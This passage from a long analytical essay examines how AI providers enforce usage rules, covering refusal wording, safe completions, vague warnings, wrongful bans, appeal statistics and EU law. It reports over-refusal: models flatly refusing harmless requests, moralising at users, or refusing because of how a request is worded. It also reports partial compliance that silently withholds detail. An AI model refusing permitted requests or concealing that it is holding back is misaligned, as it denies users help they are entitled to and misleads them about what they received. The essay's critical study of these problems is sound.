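Those figures may overstate how well the closures worked. The researchers chose people for having posted toxic comments, and people chosen at their worst tend to look better later even if nothing is done. The users also posted far less afterwards, with total comments falling from 829,417 to 146,628. Someone who comments less is more likely to post no toxic comments, even if they are no more civil than before. The study had no comparison group of similar users whose communities stayed open.

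The 18.7% is also hard to interpret. Suppose a user posted 10 toxic comments out of 500 before the closures and 3 out of 80 afterwards. The user would count as more toxic in the study because their toxic share rose from 2% to almost 4%, even though they posted seven fewer toxic comments. Some users' shares would also have risen by chance without any closures.

An earlier study of the same 15 communities, which Fan and colleagues summarise, supports a more cautious conclusion. About 16% of users left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but about 5% became much more toxic. As in the domestic violence experiments, a modest average improvement seems to have hidden a small group that got worse.

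Fan and colleagues tried to predict who would react badly to the closure. People who posted often and wrote long comments were more likely to become more toxic, while those who took part in few other communities were more likely to improve. The researchers suggest that heavy posters felt a greater loss of freedom. Those with few other communities may have persuaded themselves that the closure was justified, which psychologists call rationalization. All the measures together explained only about 7% of the variation between users, far too little to predict whom a penalty would provoke.

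The Zhihu study used the same theory to make the opposite prediction, that engaged users would react less strongly because they had more to lose by breaking the rules. A theory that can explain both results is not much help to a provider deciding whom to suspend. The difference may come from how the studies measured engagement. The Zhihu study used badges, which showed that the site valued the user, while the Reddit study used how much people posted, which showed only their own interest in posting.

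If people accept restrictions more readily when they can't escape them, AI providers will find it hard to get users to accept a ban. Users can usually switch to another model, so they have little need to persuade themselves that the ban was right.

### Would they have reoffended anyway?

People who break the rules again after a penalty may be those who would have done so anyway. Imagine 1,000 rule-breakers, of whom 200 are persistent and have a 90% chance of offending again, while the other 800 have a 10% chance. The provider catches and penalises 80% of the persistent group but only 20% of the others, who offend less often and are harder to notice. Assume that the penalty doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

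The provider then penalises 160 people from each group, and 160 of those 320 (50%) reoffend. Of the 680 people it does not penalise, 100 (about 15%) reoffend. Penalised users reoffend more than three times as often, even though the penalty did not cause anyone to reoffend.

This explanation is a serious problem for the Philadelphia study and for the link between fairness and violence in Milwaukee. Bouffard and Piquero cite evidence that people with low self-control are more likely to see penalties as unfair and to respond with anger. Such people also tend to offend more. In the pooled domestic violence experiments, a suspect's prior arrest record predicted later offences better than whether police arrested him this time.

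It can't explain the main Milwaukee result, because chance decided who faced arrest. Few studies of online penalties use random assignment, but two field experiments on Twitter randomly chose which hateful posts to report. According to the researcher's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), reporting made Twitter more likely to remove the posts, but the users who wrote them became neither more nor less active and were just as likely to post hate again. The removals seem neither to have deterred these users nor to have provoked them. However, losing one post is a much milder penalty than losing an account, and Twitter did not remove every reported post.

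The Facebook study of comments near the deletion threshold also compared very similar people. Violations fell after warnings and 24-hour suspensions, which suggests that defiance is not the usual response to mild penalties.

Most people online don't offend again soon after a penalty. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million removals of users' content by Reddit moderators between 2021 and 2025. At least three-quarters of users had no later removals. Zhou and colleagues call further violations "resistance" and attribute them to reactance, but that definition would include someone who twice forgets how to format a title. On Wikipedia, according to a study that Zhang and colleagues cite, 18% of blocked users broke the rules again and 30% left. Neither study shows what these users would have done without a penalty.

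AI providers could use the Facebook study's method to test whether penalties provoke more misuse, since their monitors also trigger a response above a set score. The Milwaukee experiment found opposite effects in different groups, which an overall average could hide. Providers would therefore need separate results for new and long-standing accounts, and for people who did and did not have a chance to respond before the penalty.

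## How refusals and restrictions are explained to users

Whether users see a penalty as unfair depends partly on how the provider explains it. Most AI users get only a few words in a refusal or a notice, whereas a driver can discuss a ticket with the police officer at the roadside. A provider can rewrite those few words without changing the rule, the threshold or the penalty, so explanation is one of the easier parts of enforcement to improve. Researchers have mostly measured how users feel about different wordings, not what they do afterwards.

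### Five responses to the same request

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared reactions to five kinds of response:

- Direct refusal: the chatbot declines and adds nothing.
- Explained refusal: it declines and gives a reason.
- Redirection: it declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance: it gives general information without any detail the user could act on, and doesn't mention that it is holding anything back.
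- Full compliance: it answers the question.

The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through the survey site Prolific. Each participant put eight prepared questions to a chatbot, four with a harmless motive and four with a malicious one. Someone asking which documents prove a person's identity, for example, played either a notary preparing for a signing or a would-be identity thief. For some participants, the chatbot fully answered the harmless questions and refused the malicious ones in one of the four ways. For the rest, it did the opposite. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The average scores work out as follows:

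| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41, less than half as much. Giving a reason for a refusal helped much less. It made the refusal seem 1.5 points more transparent but raised satisfaction by less than a point, presumably because users still didn't get what they wanted.

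Partial compliance scored highest for transparency among the four kinds of refusal, although it is the only one that conceals the decision. The ratings measure how open a response seems, which can differ from how open it is. A provider that trained its models to maximise these ratings could therefore hide refusals from users. Users may mistake a vague answer for a complete one, and so have no reason to appeal or to find out about the rule.

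### Whether malicious users resent refusals more

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal than people with a harmless one whom the chatbot had wrongly refused. That would be worrying, because correct refusals would then provoke the users most likely to do harm.

The paper's own estimates don't support this conclusion. It rests on individual coefficients from a regression that included the motive, the response, and whether the response suited the motive. The first two determine the third, so the regression cannot separate the three effects. Adding up the coefficients for each group gives a more reliable comparison. After a direct refusal, people with a harmless motive were about 3.9 points less satisfied than people with a harmless motive who got a full answer. For people with a malicious motive, the gap was 3.3 points. Frustration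 rose by 3.3 and 2.8 points, respectively. Under partial compliance, the two groups were about equally satisfied.

The experiment suggests that flat refusals annoy harmless users at least as much as malicious ones. This is a reason to worry about over-refusal, since harmless users' cooperation is the easiest for a provider to lose.

The evidence has other limits. Nobody in the experiment actually wanted to steal an identity, and the researchers could not check whether participants stayed in character. Each question got a single prewritten response, so participants couldn't reword a request or argue. The questions were also designed to look innocent. One asked how vaccines work, and almost anyone would be irritated by a chatbot that replied "I can't answer that." Users may be more forgiving of refusals when a request is obviously dangerous.

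The measure closest to behaviour was whether participants said they would use the chatbot again. Their answers suggest that direct refusals make people less willing to do so, but don't show whether they would then give up, try to get around the refusal or ask another chatbot.

### Refusals that judge the user

An explanation can also make a refusal worse if it reads as a reprimand. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and analysed the wording of the replies. The models refused in 77% of cases. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% claimed the model was unable to help.

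Models have largely stopped apologising when they refuse requests. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Newer models try to be useful instead. Across all the models, 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% provided a safer alternative.

Li and colleagues worry that refusals framed as moral judgements may shame or provoke users. They cite Zappavigna (2026), who points out that a moralising refusal presents the request itself as improper. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals criticised it on moral grounds. Expressions of concern can be insulting too. When asked how to injure someone, one model declined and urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others.

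A moralising refusal of a harmless request could meet two of Sherman's conditions for defiance, because the user may find it unfair and feel condemned as a person. A novelist who asks about poisons and gets a lecture has more reason to resent the refusal than one who is told that the model doesn't give doses.

However, Li and colleagues counted a reason as ethical if it mentioned harm or illegality, so the 70% figure does not measure moralising. "This could injure someone" falls into the same category as "this is a wrong thing to ask," but only the second condemns the user. The first may even persuade users not to try the request on other services, which citing the provider's rules would not do.

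The study did not test how users react. All its requests were harmful, so we also can't tell from it how often models lecture people who ask for something innocent. The idea that moralising refusals increase misuse is plausible but untested. A simple first test would be to add a moralising refusal to an experiment like the one by Zheng and colleagues.

### Limiting the answer instead of judging the intent

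When a request could be either harmless or dangerous, OpenAI used to train its models to answer in full or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same information about setting off fireworks remotely, one worded technically and the other more suspiciously. The model answered the first in full and flatly refused the second.

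Refusing requests based on their wording can fail honest users who phrase things badly, while helping people who hide what they want. Users who are refused also learn that the wording was the problem, which encourages them to try again.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions, which judge the answer instead of the user. During training, each response to a safety-related request earns a reward of

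r = h × s

where h is how helpful the response is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Suppose a bare refusal has s = 1 but h = 0.1. It earns 0.1. A refusal that gives a good reason and suggests something useful might have h = 0.6 and earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as the policy allows and, when it can't help directly, to explain itself and offer alternatives.

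OpenAI also changed the policy behind the score, and now asks whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier. For instance, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions. If someone openly states a plan to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to give even general information.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests. Automated graders judged GPT-5's responses safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. The researchers also tested both models on 620 biology-related requests and asked human reviewers to compare responses to 2,000 requests about illegal activity:

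| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rated the response safe | 85% | 90% |
| Reviewers found it the more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |
| Share of unsafe biology answers with moderate or high potential for harm | 42.7% | 14.7% |

GPT-5 is a more capable model than o3, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers therefore also trained two models that were identical except for this training. Reviewers found the one trained on safe completions more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It was about as safe as the other, at 90% against 87%. On malicious requests about illegal activity, automated graders found it slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. These results suggest that models can be much more helpful when they hold back dangerous details, with little or no loss of safety.

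OpenAI tested its own method, and the reviewers had not sent the requests themselves. The study does not show whether users of the new models reword fewer requests or leave less often. But there is good reason to expect less evasion, because a user gains less by disguising the purpose of a question if the limit applies to the content of the answer. In Becker's comparison, this lowers the benefit of the offence.

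Safe completions are meant to be more transparent than the partial compliance Zheng and colleagues tested. When GPT-5 was asked the technical question about fireworks, it stated that it couldn't give detailed instructions, explained that they could enable harm, and pointed to the manufacturer's data and licensed professionals. But OpenAI also trains the model to give general guidance on restricted topics without refusing outright, and users who receive such an answer may not realise that something is missing. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the refusal explicit and adding explanations and alternatives.

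### A warning that does not name the offence

Notices about a user's account can threaten a penalty. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) describes getting one from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, in July 2022. Grimm's first prompt asked for a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon, who often painted popes and crucifixions. OpenAI blocked it and warned that the request "may not follow our content policy" and that further violations could lead to automatic suspension.

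Grimm judges OpenAI's warning by standards adapted from Tyler's theory of procedural justice and finds nine injustices. The most relevant here concern what OpenAI told users. The warning didn't say which rule the user had supposedly broken. The policy it linked to banned eleven broad categories of content, including anything political or related to health, without giving reasons. OpenAI also conceded that it might be wrong about the violation, then threatened suspension in the next sentence.

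The penalty was mild, since Grimm lost only one picture. Posts on Reddit suggested that OpenAI suspended people who triggered tens of warnings in as many minutes, so a single mistake carried little risk. But a new user couldn't have known that from the warning. Cautious people would have avoided any request that might come close to breaking the rules. One former user in the study by Gao and colleagues gave up on OpenAI's image generator for fear of more warnings. People who read the forums would have had a better idea of how much they could get away with.

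The vagueness also gave Grimm a reason to test the system, and Grimm concluded that it checked prompts with an AI model rather than a list of banned words. Most users are less curious than a researcher, but anyone who has to guess at a rule may test it, and a monitor could easily mistake those tests for misuse.

This is one user's account of a product as it was in 2022, and Grimm writes as an angry critic. OpenAI may have applied its policy correctly, because the policy required images suitable for all ages and a crucifixion is violent. If so, part of the complaint is about the rule itself.

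Grimm's experience with Twitter shows that naming the rule isn't enough to make a user feel fairly treated. In October 2021, Twitter locked Grimm's account over a tweet that looked forward to oil executives facing the death penalty. Twitter named the rule, and its policy was clear enough for Grimm to find the relevant sentence easily. But the appeal form allowed only about as many characters as a tweet, Twitter rejected the appeal without giving a reason, and a second appeal went unanswered for three weeks. Grimm understood the decision but still felt badly treated because nobody seemed to have listened.

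OpenAI's notices have become less threatening since then. OpenAI now tells users of certain GPT-5.6 models when a request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." Some models and older apps instead warn users that their conversations have "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk." The newer wording doesn't accuse anyone, which suits a system that sometimes flags honest people, but it also tells them less because it doesn't name the subject. Another message, "This content can't be shown", explains as little as the direct refusals that participants disliked most. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models get an error with the code "cyber_policy", which OpenAI may send after a reply has started.

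### Whether explanations change behaviour

A survey of penalised video game players provides some evidence on whether explanations affect what people do next. *Transparency, Fairness, and Coping* (Ma, Li and Kou, 2023) analysed 290 responses, collected in May 2022, from players whom a game company had punished, mostly by restricting features or temporarily banning them.

Players who had received an explanation rated the punishment as fairer on every measure, including whether it fitted the offence and whether the company had reached it properly. Notification alone made the process seem more transparent, but not fairer. The type of punishment had no detectable effect on perceived fairness, but only 20 of the players were describing a permanent ban, so the survey could easily have missed an effect. It is therefore only weak evidence that whether a punishment is explained matters more than how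 severe it is.

Players who had received an explanation were also more likely to say that they would analyse what had gone wrong and plan how to improve. This is encouraging, but they were reporting what they intended to do, not what they had done. One survey item asked whether players could come up with "different solutions to punishments", which could include opening a second account. The companies also did not give explanations at random. They may explain clear-cut cases more often, and players who accept their punishment may be more likely to remember the explanation.

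The survey fits Tyler's theory less well than it first appears to. When Ma and colleagues compared players' perceptions, those who thought the process was fair were no more likely to plan changes to their behaviour, while those who thought it was transparent were slightly more likely to do so. This comparison is fragile because the measures of fairness overlapped so much. But it raises the possibility that explanations work mainly because people learn from them what to do differently, and only secondarily because people feel respected.

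Jhaver and colleagues, among others, have studied explanations for removed posts on Reddit. Ma and colleagues review this research and conclude that a sufficiently detailed explanation can educate users and help them reform. Where moderators choose which removals to explain, however, the explanation may not be the cause of any improvement. If moderators explain removals more carefully to newcomers who made an honest mistake, those users would probably do better afterwards anyway.

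The Facebook study of comments near the deletion threshold had a stronger design. But Facebook deleted each comment and warned its author at the same time, so the study can't show how much the explanation contributed.

An AI provider could fairly easily test whether explanations reduce misuse by randomly varying whether its notices name the rule that was broken, then counting later violations and attempts to open new accounts. Until someone does this, the evidence that explanations make enforcement feel fairer is much better than the evidence that they reduce misuse.

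### Switching users to a weaker model

OpenAI's treatment of suspected hacking in 2026 shows what can happen when users learn about a restriction late or by accident. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex in February with extra controls because, as Fortune (2026) reports, it believed the model had crossed a new threshold of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that a request to find weaknesses in code could come from someone repairing it or someone planning to break in. It warned that the company's monitors might affect legitimate developers, and it offered a programme to give security professionals wider access. The announcement didn't mention that flagged requests could go to a weaker model, although OpenAI disclosed this in its safety report.

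Users could therefore mistake the restriction for a fault, as the customer who complained on Hacker News that month did. By April the switch to the weaker model was easier to see. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an independent guide for programmers (Vaughan, 2026), describes a notice in the product and a record of the model's name in the logs. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could send all its requests to the weaker model until the user joined the access programme or the restriction expired.

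The complaints continued, but they were no longer mainly about secrecy. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, collects reports from August that ordinary programming terms such as "sync" set off the monitor. Users also reported that a flag carried over to unrelated work, and that OpenAI had sometimes blocked them from the verification process that was supposed to clear it. These complaints show that a notice is of limited use if the user can't act on it. Because affected users chose to post them, they don't show how common the problem is.

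One developer made a similar point on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*. The developer had been building a tool to export account records from the company's own software and had already appealed. The developer asked how to do legitimate work without triggering the system again, which the appeal had evidently not made clear, but did not ask OpenAI to reconsider.

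An explanation can also be wrong. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, a November 2026 VPNLab article, summarises 404 Media's reporting on people who used AI to study how their own gadgets work. OpenAI warned or banned some of them for "cyber abuse", including one who was examining Samsung televisions. The first reports of bans date from 12 October. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental". OpenAI allows this kind of work, so for those two weeks the stated reason misled users about its rules and insultingly labelled something harmless as abuse.

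Hidden restrictions may also make users suspicious of ordinary faults. In August 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed that their usage limits seemed to differ. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026), a Chinese news report, an OpenAI manager replied that the company had investigated and that reselling or sharing access triggers its risk controls. A user with an unusually low limit might reasonably wonder whether it was a penalty, a mistake or a normal variation in the service.

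### How much to reveal

The rules can change without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked several models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model, and GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had announced. But in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication, both without any announcement from OpenAI. A user who got one of these refusals could not have known whether it came from a new rule or a malfunction.

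Providers have a reason to keep some things secret, because an explanation, like a warning, may help committed offenders as well as honest users. Suppose a provider flags 1,000 people, of whom 950 broke a rule by accident and 50 are committed offenders. If it tells them nothing, 300 of the accidental violators break the rule again and 20 of the offenders get harmful help. If it explains the rule, those numbers become 200 and 22. Explaining prevents 100 minor violations but allows two additional serious ones, so it is worthwhile unless a serious violation does more than 50 times as much harm as a minor one.

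These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the answer depends on the subject. For insults or borderline pictures, serious cases are unlikely to be 50 times worse than minor ones, so the provider should explain its refusals. For biological weapons, serious cases could be millions of times worse, and even a small advantage to an offender would outweigh much confusion among honest users. Explaining a refusal on that subject in detail can also be dangerous, because identifying the hazardous part of a question may tell the user which part matters.

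Silent restrictions are also less effective against committed offenders than they look. Someone who needs working code for an attack will notice when the code stops working, and someone with several accounts can compare them. An honest user with one account may put up with worse answers for weeks. Honest users may therefore take the longest to find out, and they could be most of those affected if the monitor makes many mistakes. Silence is easiest to justify for a short period while investigators are gathering evidence about a dangerous user and don't want to alert them.

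In most other cases, a provider can explain a restriction as it would a warning, by naming the published rule but not the signal that triggered the monitor. It can also tell users how long the restriction will last and how to contest it. An offender would learn that the provider is watching, but would probably have soon worked that out from a weaker model's answers.

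## Wrongful bans and appeals

Users who broke no rule need the provider to lift the penalty, whereas an explanation can help those who broke one by accident. Banning someone who wasn't misusing the system prevents no misuse, and it may provoke defiance because it is so unfair. The more wrongful bans there are, the more they weaken harsh enforcement, and strict thresholds can produce a surprising number of them.

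### How an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose a provider has 100 million users and 0.5% of them, or 500,000, break its rules. Its detector catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 475,000 violators and 497,500 of the 99.5 million other users, so just over half of the flagged users would be innocent.

The detector makes the right call for 99.5% of innocent users, which sounds excellent. The trouble is that innocent users outnumber violators by 199 to 1, so a tiny error rate among them produces as many flags as a very high success rate among violators. The rarer the violation, the worse this gets, even if the detector stays exactly as accurate:

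| Share of accounts that violate | Violators flagged | Innocent users flagged | Innocent share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,750,000 | 475,000 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 475,000 | 497,500 | 51% |
| 0.05% | 47,500 | 499,750 | 91% |
| 0.005% | 4,750 | 499,975 | 99% |

The most serious kinds of misuse, such as weapons work, are probably among the rarest. A detector for them could therefore be as accurate as a spam detector and still be wrong nearly every time it flags someone. Immediate bans are easiest to justify for these offences, but because so many of the flags could be false, providers also have the most reason to check them carefully.

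Lowering the detection threshold increases the number of innocent users flagged for each violator caught. Suppose the provider in the example adjusts its detector to catch 99% of violators, and the share of innocent users it flags rises to 2%. It would flag 20,000 more violators and about 1.5 million more innocent users, or 75 innocent users for each additional violator.

These mistakes hardly affect deterrence in Becker's comparison. In the original example, an innocent user has a 0.5% chance of being flagged and a violator has a 95% chance, so obeying the rules is still much safer. If the provider rechecked every account each month and made fresh mistakes each time, the innocent user's risk would reach only about 6% over a year. The mistakes are more likely to do damage through the complaints other users hear. If the provider bans everyone it flags, half of the people who complain to friends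 or on a forum have a genuine grievance, and users who read the complaints can't tell which ones are justified.

### What a second review changes

Now suppose reviewers check every flag before the provider acts, and they confirm 95% of the violators and clear 90% of the innocent users. The provider then bans 451,250 violators and 49,750 innocent users, so the innocent share of bans falls from 51% to 10%. However, the reviewers also wrongly clear 23,750 violators. To spare as many innocent users without review, the provider would have to make its detector one-tenth as likely to flag them, and it would probably miss many more violators.

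Human review only works if the reviewers have information the detector lacked. A security researcher's request can look just like a hacker's to both people and software. If reviewers see only the suspicious messages and clear half of the innocent users, the other 248,750 still lose their accounts and make up 36% of all bans. Often the missing information is the user's goal, and the easiest way to learn it is to ask before closing the account.

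Reviews also take time. At five minutes each, the 972,500 flags in the example would take about 81,000 hours, or a year's work for about 45 people. A large AI company can afford to hire that many. But Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and spending five minutes on each would have required more than a thousand people working full-time for those six months. It probably checked many of those accounts in batches or left them to software.

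OpenAI said in its EU transparency report for 2024 that violations that can lead to a ban are typically found through manual review by trained staff. In the section on accuracy and possible error rates, it described how it supervises these reviewers but did not say how often they are wrong.

### Anthropic's bans, appeals and overturns

An appeal is also a second review, but it happens after the ban and only if the user asks for it. Anthropic has published half-yearly totals since the second half of 2024, in which an "overturn" is a ban it reversed on appeal.

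| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

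In the latest period, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people. It may also have become better at recognising its mistakes, or more willing to give people a second chance. More of the bans may also have been for reasons that users could easily disprove, for instance by showing where they live.

The added grounds for a ban, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, don't explain the jump by themselves. Anthropic had not listed them in August 2025, but they were in place by January 2026, when the overturn rate was still 3.3%, according to Anthropic's figures. The company may have enforced them much more strictly in 2026, but we can't tell from the totals.

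### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The table does not show that Anthropic is wrong about 10.6% of the time, or 0.37% of the time.

The rate of overturns per appeal covers only the 3.5% of bans that were appealed. People who know they did nothing wrong presumably appeal more often than others, which would make this rate higher than the share of all bans that were mistaken. But reviewers may also reject good appeals, which would lower the rate. An overturn doesn't always mean the ban was a mistake, since a reviewer may forgive a real violation. Anthropic also warns users that its replies are slower than normal, so some of the 398,000 appeals may still have been unanswered when it counted the overturns.

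Dividing overturned bans by total bans counts every ban that wasn't appealed as correct. Some innocent users don't appeal because they never see a notice, or because they have so little saved in a free account that they open another one or use a rival service instead. Spammers' bulk accounts also lower the rate if their owners don't appeal.

Two invented scenarios show how little the published numbers reveal. Both match Anthropic's 11.4 million bans and 42,000 overturns:

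| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent users banned | 60,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Share of all bans that were wrong | 0.5% | 18% |
| Innocent users who appealed | 80% | 10% |
| Their appeals that succeeded | 87.5% | 20% |
| Overturns | 42,000 | 42,000 |

To find the true rate of wrongful bans, Anthropic would need to select bans at random, whether or not the user appealed, and have people recheck them without knowing the original reason. If 5% of bans were wrong, a sample of only 2,000 would put the estimate within about one percentage point. Bulk-created accounts would be best sampled separately, because they could otherwise make up most of the sample. Anthropic's half-yearly pages contain no such audit.

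### Figures from other companies

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI does publish counts of its moderation of EU users. However, its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings as suspensions of service and may record several actions for one piece of content, so these counts are not directly comparable with Anthropic's bans.

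Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 also omits Gemini, because the report covers only services that the EU had designated as very large.

Social media companies reverse a far larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic, which reversed 10.6%. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals in late 2025. These figures don't show why Anthropic's rate is lower. Most of the social media decisions concern individual posts, which moderators can easily misjudge. People who appeal chatbot bans may also include many spammers who were correctly banned, or Anthropic may be stricter with appeals.

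### Mistaken suspensions at OpenAI

On 5 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI suspended users who had done nothing wrong. *OpenAI incident* (2026), Pingoru's copy of the company's status updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions just under two hours later. *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), Pulsetic's copy of the updates, shows that OpenAI had restored access and emailed the affected users by 16:09.

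That quick recovery is little evidence of how OpenAI handles ordinary mistakes, because engineers can see that something has broken when a fault locks out many people at once. If a monitor misjudges one person, that person's appeal may be the only sign of trouble. One of the people OpenAI banned for reverse engineering, a security researcher, waited 11 days for an apology and a restored account, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report.

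A larger wave of complaints began on 7 November. Users, some paying $200 a month, wrote that OpenAI had closed their accounts without emailing them. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), a VPNLab article, adds that OpenAI rejected several users' appeals within minutes. OpenAI said in its 2024 report that a person reviews each appeal, but a few minutes leaves little time for a careful review.

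It isn't clear how many of these bans were mistakes. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), another Chinese report, lists the accounts that seemed worst affected, including those registered in bulk, shared, or used to resell access. Many of their owners had probably broken OpenAI's terms. Other users said they had only used their accounts normally, though resellers might say the same. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes users' reports as unverified. OpenAI's support account told users how to appeal but did not explain the closures.

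The silence was harmful even if every ban was correct, because honest customers could not tell which behaviour to avoid. Users were left to guess at the reasons, and their guesses included a joke that a manager who had just arrived from Anthropic had brought her banning habits with her.

The harm from a wrongful ban depends on how long it lasts and what the user loses. 机器之心 mentions half-finished projects and client work. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can take, depending on the violation. This makes a mistaken ban less harmful without making a correct one less effective. In the earlier comparison between warning and banning, it lowers L, the loss from banning someone who would have caused no harm, so an early ban is easier to justify.

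### Claude users with Russian passports

In October 2026, people with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had banned them just after they verified their identity. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Claude is available, who used it for work. When Anthropic asked him to verify his identity, he uploaded his passport and immediately lost his account. The company had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans.

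An earlier set of complaints came from users inside Russia, who reported bans from 1 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Among them was a manager at the technology company Yandex. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so banning people there enforces a published rule. That rule covers location, and Meduza found no mention of nationality or citizenship in it. If Anthropic banned the man in New Zealand for his passport alone, the ban was wrongful under its own published policy.

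Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) points out that no independently verified evidence shows that nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic may have asked the Russian users for identification because it already suspected them, perhaps after they had connected from Russia on a trip home. Russians who passed the check had little reason to post about it. Some Chinese citizens reported passing even though China is also unsupported, which counts against a simple rule based on passports.

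Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza and Tech Times UK published their articles. In *Identity verification on Claude*, it says in general terms that the checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, and that it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. A ban based on nationality would be hard to reconcile with that limit on how the data is used.

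The user in Georgia published what he said was Anthropic's letter. According to the letter, automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of usage policy violations, and staff had confirmed the finding. It didn't name a rule or describe anything he had done. An innocent person could hardly answer such a letter, because it contains no specific claim to deny. Another user appealed and lost.

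### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses this problem directly, but mostly for social media. It gives users three protections that matter here:

- Reasons. Under Article 17, a company that suspends or ends a user's service because of illegal or forbidden content must promptly give clear and specific reasons, including the facts it relied on.
- Complaints. Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires a free electronic complaint system that stays open to the user for at least six months after the decision.
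- Outside review. Users can take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Its decision does not bind the company. Coimisiún na Meán's *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, says that users can still go to court at any stage.

A letter like the one from Georgia would probably not satisfy Article 17, although the article would not have applied there because Georgia is outside the EU. OpenAI's general statement that it "may" give reasons also commits it to less than the article requires.

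EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) sets out the definitions in the act that determine which services have these duties. Hosting services, which store information for their users, must give reasons. Only online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, have the duties on complaints and outside review. A chatbot that saves private conversations arguably hosts them but doesn't publish them, so someone banned over a private chat may have a right to reasons but no right under the act to complain.

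The companies' own reports reflect this uncertainty. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT's chat interface and search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator. It says users may challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the act.

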